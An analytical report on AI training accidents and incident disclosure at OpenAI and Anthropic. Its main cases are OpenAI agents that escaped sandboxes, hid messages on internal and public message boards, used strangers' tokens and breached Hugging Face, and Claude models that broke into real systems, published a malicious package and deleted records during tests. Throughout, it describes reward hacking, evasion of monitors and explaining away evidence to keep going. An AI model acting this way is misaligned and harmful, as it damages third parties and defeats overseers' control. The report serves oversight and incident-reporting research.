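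OpenAI argued that the exposure had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning revealed misbehaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no difference on that measure, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

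Redwood's reviewer said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news had caused him. His remaining concern was about rare behaviour. If GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader had marked it down only in those, that would be about 15 episodes in every million. That is too few to show up in OpenAI's tests, but the total amount of training is so large that it might still be enough to teach the model not to mention such things. The reviewer put the chance that anything of this sort had happened at perhaps 3%.

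To judge that risk better, an outsider would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which OpenAI left out because it is commercially sensitive. OpenAI added answers to most of the reviewer's important questions before publication, but the reviewer still thought the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

### System cards as a channel of disclosure

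In its documents, Anthropic gives figures, admits uncertainty and has provided enough information for outsiders to criticise it. But it publishes them according to its release schedule rather than when accidents happen. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company publishes a system card with each major release. It also publishes risk reports covering all its models at the time, but not necessarily with every new model. A customer relying on Opus 4.6 who wanted to know about the exposure would have needed that model's February system card and an April risk document about Mythos Preview, a model the customer probably could not use.

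A developer can amend a system card after release. By 6 March Anthropic had revised the Opus 4.6 card four times, in some cases to correct a test score by a tenth of a percentage point. However, the developer decides what to amend and how prominently. The sentence about the smaller exposure is on page 146 of a card of more than 200 pages, in a section on hidden codes. Anthropic also redacted part of its April passage on the larger exposure, for intellectual property reasons, and marked the redaction. Its own technical staff and some outside reviewers could see the missing text.

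Models that are never released leave a bigger gap in the public record. The public knows about the GPT-2 sign error only because the researchers chose to include it in a paper. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's training had also rewarded agents for methods nobody intended, but the unreleased prototype involved would not normally have had a system card. If a developer abandons a model because its training went badly wrong, the accident may be more instructive than anything in its replacement's system card.

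### What a full record could answer

The published cases cannot show how often training accidents happen. Anthropic said its checks on Mythos Preview's training tasks had found and fixed many problems but missed others. It gave no count and had not measured how well the checks worked. It did test part of its monitoring during training, and that part caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. A complete list of the faults found, with the number of tasks checked, would give a rough error rate and show whether it was falling. The rate would still depend on how thoroughly the developer looked, as OpenAI's scan showed.

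It is also hard to tell how long these errors last. The sign error went unnoticed for a night, and OpenAI began to correct GPT-4o about three days after the rollout started. For the larger Claude error, Anthropic's April account omits both the date it entered the code and the date someone found it. The error affected models released in February as well as Opus 4.7. The code's change history should contain the first date, and an internal ticket should contain the second. Together, the two dates would show which models need to be checked again.

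Lasting effects are the hardest part of an accident to establish. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in a day because it still had the previous version. An exposure may be harder to undo, because developers use the output of old models to train new ones. Training for Opus 4.6, for example, began with examples of reasoning from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. If a model has learned to leave certain thoughts out of its reasoning, its successors may learn to do the same from its transcripts, even after engineers have fixed the error. A full record would therefore list which models supplied training data for which others, along with the results of any run that the developer repeated without the fault. OpenAI's second run of GPT-5.4 Instant is the only such repeat among these cases, and Redwood still wanted similar experiments on whether models stop mentioning their bad intentions.

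## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: the warnings that came first

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also began in training. Two months earlier, some of OpenAI's agents started looking for ways around training tasks that they could not complete as set. OpenAI's systems recorded much of what the agents did next, and employees noticed parts of it three times before the attack, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. OpenAI acted most firmly the third time, when it took a compromised service offline, but it resumed the tests two days later.

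### May: notes in the package store

The first of these tasks that OpenAI describes dates from 8 May. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, which made the task impossible. OpenAI had not intended this. The agent kept trying, and it tried to make the internal package store, which ran on Artifactory, software made by the company JFrog, fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file in the store.

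Four days later another agent left the note asking for a protein file. On 13 May other agents began to find such notes and add their own, which turned the store into a message board. OpenAI had given them all the same login to the store, so they could do this without hacking anything.

Some agents also used other people's accounts. On 13 May an agent that did have web access looked for the protein file on Hugging Face, using an access token (a code that works like a password) that one of the site's users had left exposed. On 26 May agents searching for a missing file used six exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a relay there for reaching other websites. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, although that attack also started with the use of strangers' logins.

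By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the package store to reach the internet from tasks that were supposed to be offline, relying partly on tips from the message board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say whom the team told or what it decided. Agents kept using the store throughout June.

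Hugging Face could probably have made the most use of a report in May. It could have cancelled the six tokens and searched for others that its users had exposed. That alone would probably not have stopped the July attack, for which the agents found 14 working tokens in a single public dataset. But when a swarm of unidentified agents arrived, Hugging Face would have known at least one company to call. JFrog could have started fixing the flaw in its product, though the agents found different flaws in June and July.

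All of this depends on what OpenAI's staff had noticed. OpenAI says the team saw the board and the internet access, but doesn't say whether it saw the tokens. There is no sign that any employee had read the first notes when they appeared, so nobody could have reported them then.

### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation used another flaw to give themselves administrator rights over the package store. They created two administrator accounts and later installed scripts that let them run commands on the store at any time.

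The port sweep alert came the next day. The responders traced it to the evaluation and worked out that the agents were using the store as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. By 27 June, two groups of employees had seen the message board, a month apart. The on-call staff still advised letting the run continue. The responders apparently had not discovered that the agents took control of the store the day before the alert, since OpenAI dates that discovery to 5 July.

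OpenAI does not explain the on-call advice. One likely reason is that ExploitGym tells agents to attack software, so signs of hacking could look like the test working as intended. Staff had also seen similar incidents before. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who said these "have been happening for a while" and that the company always tried to patch the holes models had used to escape. The employee also said evaluations ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

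The workload may also have contributed, because an alert with a known cause is easy to close when employees are busy. According to a Reuters report quoted in a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, the company often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

A report to a regulator on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, would probably have described the event as minor, because the people writing it thought it was. An official without the logs would have had little reason to disagree. A form with specific questions might have worked better. If OpenAI had needed to state whether the agents had communicated with each other or reached the internet, someone would have had to ask around, and the team that had noticed both in May could have answered.

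### The compromised service of 5 July

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked the package store offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and this time responders found an unauthorised administrator account, along with the agents' scripts and changes to the store's settings. They shut the store down, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they removed the shared login, blocked the routes the agents had used and brought a rebuilt store online. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

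This was an incident by the definitions used here, because the agents had broken a limit and put a service out of action. OpenAI's staff responded much as they would have to a human intruder: they shut the agents out and fixed the vulnerability. But the same agents were going back to work on the same test, parts of which were impossible, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone had asked whether they would try again. The leaders of the response still didn't know about the message board, although the responders of 27 June had identified it. Rebuilding the store happened to wipe the board.

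OpenAI did report part of this event to an outsider on 6 July, when it told JFrog about the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights. This is the closest the case comes to a real test of early reporting, and the report did not prevent the attack. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again through the rebuilt store. JFrog could repair the flaw OpenAI had described, but it had no authority over OpenAI's evaluations and no particular reason to ask why agents were attacking its software.

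Before the evaluations restarted, an outsider with more authority might have asked for evidence that the agents would stay inside the sandbox, but would have had only two days to read the report, understand it and object. Few regulators work that fast, so only OpenAI was well placed to delay the restart.

### Two weeks in July

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations. |
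| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and build a new message board, hiding messages in the names of folders. |
| 9 July | Agents take over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and later use it as a base for the attack. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face tokens and posts them on the board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service. |
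| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous system of AI agents has attacked it, without knowing whose. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the breach has affected its data. |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that have broken into its own research systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack and tells the company. |
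| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly. |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the evaluation, each supposed to work alone. In the METR and Redwood Research inquiry, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted about 1,200 agents that used the main message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by the end of 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents read the board and declined to join in, and a few objected to particular tactics.

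The research prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories and took some private data. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers) in less than 13 hours. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

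When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July, it said the agents had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the correct answer to any task, but they had read the test's published description and expected the scorer to check how they had got the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

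OpenAI had investigated for only one day when it gave its first account, so the error is understandable, but it matters for reporting rules. Guarding the answers better is the obvious remedy if agents steal them, but it will not help much if agents already have the answers and are trying to make a cheat look legitimate. A regulator that accepts a quick first report therefore needs a second one after someone has read the transcripts.

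OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and had called in the FBI before the two companies shared what they knew, according to The Decoder's summary of Reuters' reporting. When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, OpenAI's own systems already held the evidence, but nobody had connected it to the attack.

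The 19 July alert concerned different activity, in which agents were using the package store to get into OpenAI's own research systems. A monitoring tool detected unusual use of the store's credentials at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and took full control of a machine the store ran on.

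The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, so the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same event. OpenAI's responders also removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages.

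### How training had rewarded unintended methods

OpenAI's researchers reviewed the training of the models involved to find out why the agents behaved this way. They used AI monitors to search millions of transcripts for cheating, probing and unauthorised messages. In some cases, training had rewarded the agents for this behaviour.

In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw in the set-up that let it read the hidden copy, which it then submitted as its own work. The submission matched perfectly and received a high reward, so training made this kind of shortcut more likely.

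Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, which offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had more privileges than it should have, and used them to change the time directly. In cases like this, the scorer recorded only that the agent had completed the task.

OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research prototype. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were supposed to keep separate, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from legitimate training in which agents used an official tool to work together. An agent would leave a note for its own later use, another would find it and infer that other agents were present, and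 cooperating would then help both score well.

Impossible tasks made matters worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can. The longer the agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the board.

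This is good evidence that scorers rewarded the wrong behaviour, but weaker evidence that the rewards caused the attack. OpenAI did not report retraining the prototype without the faulty tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the summary that accompanied the technical report, says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". A model's instructions also have a large effect. In a test OpenAI built after the attack, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the standing instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

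According to the technical report, OpenAI trained the research prototype in May and June, while agents in training had access to the first message board and the internet. When the prototype's agents lost the board in July, they built another within three days of the rebuilt store going online. Responding to the May warning late that month could have removed the opportunity to learn this behaviour. Repairing the store could not undo the training, which had already happened by 5 July.

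### Would earlier reporting have prevented the attack?

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, it changed "could" to "should", admitting that it ought to have acted sooner. Neither wording means that acting sooner would have stopped the attack. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, is a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

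OpenAI's researchers found the trail from May to July by searching for behaviour they already knew had led to an attack, using monitors they had improved for the purpose. The staff on call in June had neither that knowledge nor those monitors. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff closed in the same months without any harm following, so outsiders cannot tell how much the alert of 27 June stood out. If there were hundreds like it, a rule requiring OpenAI to report them all could have made the important one harder to notice.

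People also can't report what none of them understands. The employees who saw the message board in May, those who traced the port sweep in June and the leaders who handled the outage in July each knew part of what had happened, and a report from any one of these groups would have covered only that part. A regulator would have needed at least two of the reports and would have had to notice that they described the same board.

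The models' capabilities were easier to foresee. Barry (2026) points out in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks already implied that frontier models could carry out an attack of this kind. Outsiders did not know that agents at OpenAI were already escaping and cooperating without being told to. An outside expert who had known both facts in June would have had reason to worry.

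Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, the New York Times reported on 29 September. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. The newspaper based its report on messages it had seen, and Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of the report in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

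These emails make it harder to blame the failure entirely on missing information. The leaders who handled the July outage may not have known about the message board, but executives had heard that monitoring was weak. A duty to report near misses would not have covered the emails, because they described a hazard rather than a particular event. The employees would have needed a protected way to raise their concerns outside the company.

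On this evidence, a report in late May would have had the best chance of making a difference, because more than six weeks remained before the attack and the prototype was still in training. Even then, the benefit would probably have come from inside OpenAI. To write the report, someone would have had to find out how the agents were reaching the internet and get a senior person to approve the explanation, and that senior person would then have known about the board in July. By 5 July, the only thing likely to help was a decision to keep the evaluations closed, which OpenAI could have made without telling anyone.

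### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and stopped all use and training of the research prototype on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It began rebuilding its sandboxes so that agents would need to defeat several independent barriers to reach the internet. For future training, it is expanding its use of scorers that reward an agent for recognising a broken task and stopping.

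The changes to incident response address the missed warnings more directly. OpenAI will add new escalation rules to its existing response plan, covering attempts to leave a sandbox and unauthorised messages between agents, among other things. The plan will also specify which teams must take part, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. With any of these provisions in place, the news could have reached more senior staff in late May and on 27 June.

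OpenAI also connected its monitors of the models' written reasoning to an alarm system. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying action, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the run continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it.

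The new rule might still have failed on 27 June. The alert that day was correct, but the responders had an explanation for it. They could have decided that port sweeps were normal in a hacking test and classed the alert as false. The rule works only if staff understand that activity can be dangerous even when they can explain it, which is why the list of behaviours they must escalate is so important.

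OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the agents' activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often stated in their reasoning that they were outside the limits of the task. But OpenAI tested the monitors on an attack it had already studied, and it did not say how often they raise false alarms. If they page staff constantly, the on-call team will soon have the same trouble keeping up. The monitors also depend on models continuing to write down their intentions, and the training errors described in the previous section could make them do so less often.

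OpenAI's plan mentions notifying affected parties "where appropriate". It does not promise to tell regulators or other developers about future near misses.

### Disclosure in stages and the demands for documents

The public learned about the precursors gradually. OpenAI's statement of 21 July did not mention the message board or the takeover of the package store, which its staff had discovered on 5 July. Three days after the statement, Reuters reported that an agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's restrictions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

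OpenAI first publicly described the earlier break-in on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). The technical report followed on 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that it omitted the instructions researchers had given the agents, and found it less technical than Hugging Face's own post-mortem, which included code and evidence from its systems.

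Before OpenAI had finished, the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, told the company on 3 August to preserve 11 categories of material. These included records of earlier intrusions by its agents, notes the agents had left for one another, and any complaints or recommendations about safeguards in testing. The attorneys general warned that a court could penalise OpenAI for failing to preserve this material. They also told the company to stop running evaluations of this kind until it could show that it could control them.

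The letter only asked OpenAI to keep its records, but on 24 August Alabama demanded to see them. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, several of which go well beyond the July attack. One covers every other case in which an OpenAI agent entered a computer or account without permission. Another covers policies for keeping evaluations safe, along with any concerns that such policies were missing.

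California's attorney general served his own subpoena at the start of October, when OpenAI had already notified 100 third parties of misaligned activity by its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware then opened an investigation, a year after approving OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

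These demands cover the internal records that would be most useful to a near-miss scheme, but for a different purpose. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's law on deceptive trade practices, so OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to contest each request and withhold what they can. Nothing obliges the state to pass on technical lessons to other developers. The attorneys general knew what to ask for only because the attack had become public and journalists had found some of the earlier signs.

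The subpoenas may also affect what employees are willing to write down. The 15 attorneys general insisted that OpenAI not punish anyone for protected whistleblowing. But Alabama has ordered the company to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and to hand over related documents. That would help investigators learn who knew what in May and June, but an engineer who emails a manager about a weak sandbox could become a named witness in a state investigation.

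## What developers found when they searched their old test logs

A subpoena can make a company hand over its records, but usually only after the harm those records might have prevented. Anthropic had been storing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for months when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led it to search them. By the second day of the search, it had found three break-ins by Claude models, some dating from April.

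### Three break-ins in the stored transcripts

All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

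In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real website and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm of the three cases. In a summary published in September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

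Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. A document in the exercise told the fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist, so Claude gave its package that name. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers required a phone number. Claude looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, then found a provider that required neither a phone number nor payment. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which leaked credentials that Claude then used to get into that company's database.

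In the third case, a research model that Anthropic does not plan to release scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It used SQL injection, a well-known way of sending unauthorized commands to a database, and login details from an exposed debugging page. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the search began, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the break-ins, so the public might never have heard about them without the search.

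### Why the transcripts went unread

A month later, Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had watched some high-risk tests live but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three cases involved six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of one transcript in ten would have had a 53% chance of missing all six (0.9⁶), and a sample of one in a hundred would have had a 94% chance.

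Anthropic had been paying more attention to other records. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, and they undid three days of training to remove the behavior. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults during that time. Its security team also led a company-wide effort to protect its systems, and about 150 product engineers were reassigned to work on it. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outside companies.

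Automated monitors flagged some faulty training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. OpenAI's staff had made a similar mistake with the port sweep alert of 27 June.

After July, Anthropic built a program that blocks a model's attempts to probe or leave a test environment and alerts a person. It also advised outside testers to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, confirm that the task has a solution, and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". In the July exercises, Claude had instead been told that there was no internet access, which was false and gave it a reason to treat real websites as fake. Any developer can adopt these precautions without seeing the transcripts.

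Anthropic also ran monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. The monitors found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had exploited, though no model had compromised an outside system. Some of these cases were probably near misses, but the post describes them much more briefly than the break-ins, so outsiders learn little about them.

### The wider search and a corrected explanation

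Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts for its July search, and the agent missed a batch. Staff found that batch in August, after the search had finished, only because they were collecting files requested by METR, an outside organisation that had agreed to investigate. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and went on to break into other organisations' systems. SecurityWeek reported that this exercise also came from Irregular.

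Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and the logs of subagents (helpers to which an agent assigns part of a task). An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged, about 2% of the total. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic published the results on 9 September, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026).

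The September report also withdrew much of the July explanation. In July, Anthropic had said the cases were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. The evidence for this belief was mostly Claude's written reasoning, in which it repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

Researchers then tested that explanation on the Mythos 5 run. They showed each result from the model's tools, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies answered yes for 79% of the results. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence about 1% of the time. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention this, but it took about as many harmful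 steps as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told explicitly that the server was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. One of July's more reassuring findings was that the research model had stopped when it worked out that its target was real. But it continued the attack in most replays, so stopping may have been luck.

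These replays are imperfect evidence because they start partway through a run that has already gone wrong, and in the longer ones another AI model invents the computer's responses. They still matter for choosing a remedy. If Claude had made an honest mistake, closing the internet connection would have been enough, but a model that explains away evidence may do so again wherever a safeguard fails. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that industry critics attribute many of the year's incidents to the companies' own security lapses. Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened in a properly closed environment, so the critics are right about security in these cases, though July's account was still wrong about the models.

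The full transcripts made this second analysis possible, and the analysis led to a new test. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic's pre-release tests had included nothing like this exercise. The company also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other developers can check the analysis or build their own tests.

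The September search relied on an AI model to read transcripts, and a result from a similar method casts some doubt on its findings. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the reasoning that the internet was simulated. The search did find the Mythos 5 run again, but that is easier than finding a break-in nobody knows about.

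The search also looked for incidents of "similar or worse severity", so it could have left out milder ones. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around sites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use, and that the company had cut off live web access for internal evaluations (Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). A submitted form is a minor nuisance for whoever receives it, but an agent that ignores a website's limits in ordinary work shows the same disregard for boundaries as in the July cases, on a smaller scale.

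### What other companies and outsiders found

Anthropic had urged other developers to search their own logs. On 5 August, six days after Anthropic's report, Meta revealed that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing. It was the third such disclosure in a few weeks, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Meta said that the model had exploited a security flaw in an outside service, much as in the cases other companies had reported (Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026)). That description doesn't include the service, the flaw or any dates, so other developers can't use it to work out what to check or how long the discovery took.

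In two other cases, the organisation running the test found the problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its security evaluations. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that one agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems. In the Mythos 5 case, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In August OpenAI described incidents in outside testers' environments, including one in which a misconfiguration had let its models reach the public internet, the same kind of mistake that had let Anthropic's models get online.

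Outsiders found many of the incidents that followed. In May, OpenAI's agents were doing timed tasks that involved looking up information on the web, with supposedly read-only access to websites. The agents found that they could edit DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki, and used it as a message board. They kept posting after its administrator began deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The administrator was therefore among the first people to see the problem, but had no obvious way of knowing whose agents they were.

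Four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, made the activity public on 4 September. The agents had exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks (Willison (2026), *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it (Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The company responded that it needed to expand its disclosure practices and that the industry had no clear standard for such reports.

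Within days, researchers had identified at least 12 more websites that the agents had used, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) drew on six independent investigations and noted that the behaviour did not amount to hacking. The researchers could find these sites because the agents had left their messages on public pages, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could have searched the package store in the same way.

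The most disputed case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines on 18 June when it entered parts of the scheme's statistics portal that the government says were not public. OpenAI notified the government 84 days later (Novaknown (2026), *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later*). Two weeks after that, on 24 September, the government announced that an agent had hacked the portal (Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

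OpenAI said that its model had accessed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had also written files to an internal server, though investigators were still trying to establish whether this had happened. Neither side had any evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The agent may not have needed to break in. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that archived versions of the website's code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent's activity log would probably show whether it had followed that code or got around a refusal, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released any logs when he wrote.

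The day after the Australian announcement, OpenAI disclosed that a continuing review of its agents' internet use had found them using two US Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It said the agents had accessed only public information and compromised nothing. On the same day Transluce, an independent research lab that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Department of Education's civil rights office (Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). The department found no sign that its systems had been affected.

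Transluce had given OpenAI data it found on the open web that revealed more about the agents' activity on government sites. It also reported unwanted activity on sites belonging to the Justice and Commerce departments and five states, though it could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI. A website's owner can also see in its server logs that a visitor misbehaved, but often can't tell who sent it. If the developer doesn't recognise the activity in its own transcripts, the owner may never find out who was responsible.

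The delays in four of these cases were long, whoever made the discovery.

| Event | Who found it | Time until it became public |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into other organisations' systems, January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | About eight months |
| The earliest of the break-ins reported in July, April 2026 | Anthropic, on 24 July | Three to four months |
| OpenAI's agents begin posting on the German wiki, May 2026 | Outside researchers, though OpenAI already knew | Three to four months |
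| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, which told the government | 98 days |

For the three break-ins, nearly all the delay came before anyone at Anthropic had read the transcripts. Once staff found the break-ins, the company told the victims in three days and the public in six. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have made little difference in these cases. It could have mattered more for the wiki, because OpenAI had known about it for weeks.

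### How often does this happen?

Anthropic's July report is unusual in giving both the number of incidents and the number of runs searched. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of roughly one in 47,000. Because the count is so small, another batch of the same size could easily have produced one incident or seven.

The usual way to express that uncertainty is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events that happen independently and at a constant average rate. If a batch of this size produces μ incidents on average, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

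P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

A 95% interval contains the values of μ that are reasonably consistent with a count of three. The lower end is 0.62, the value at which three or more incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 8.77, the value at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing 141,006 by each figure gives a range from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000, so the highest plausible rate is 14 times the lowest.

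Even that range is too narrow, because the events were not independent. One of the three incidents covered four runs of the same exercise, all of which attacked the same company because of the same coincidence of names. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate, but the four runs are not separate pieces of evidence. The three incidents also had a common cause, since they all came from exercises supplied by Irregular that had the same unintended internet access. A developer that used a different supplier might have had no incidents, and one that used Irregular more heavily might have had dozens.

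The choice of what to divide by matters even more.

| What is counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 evaluation runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| 6 runs | 141,006 evaluation runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

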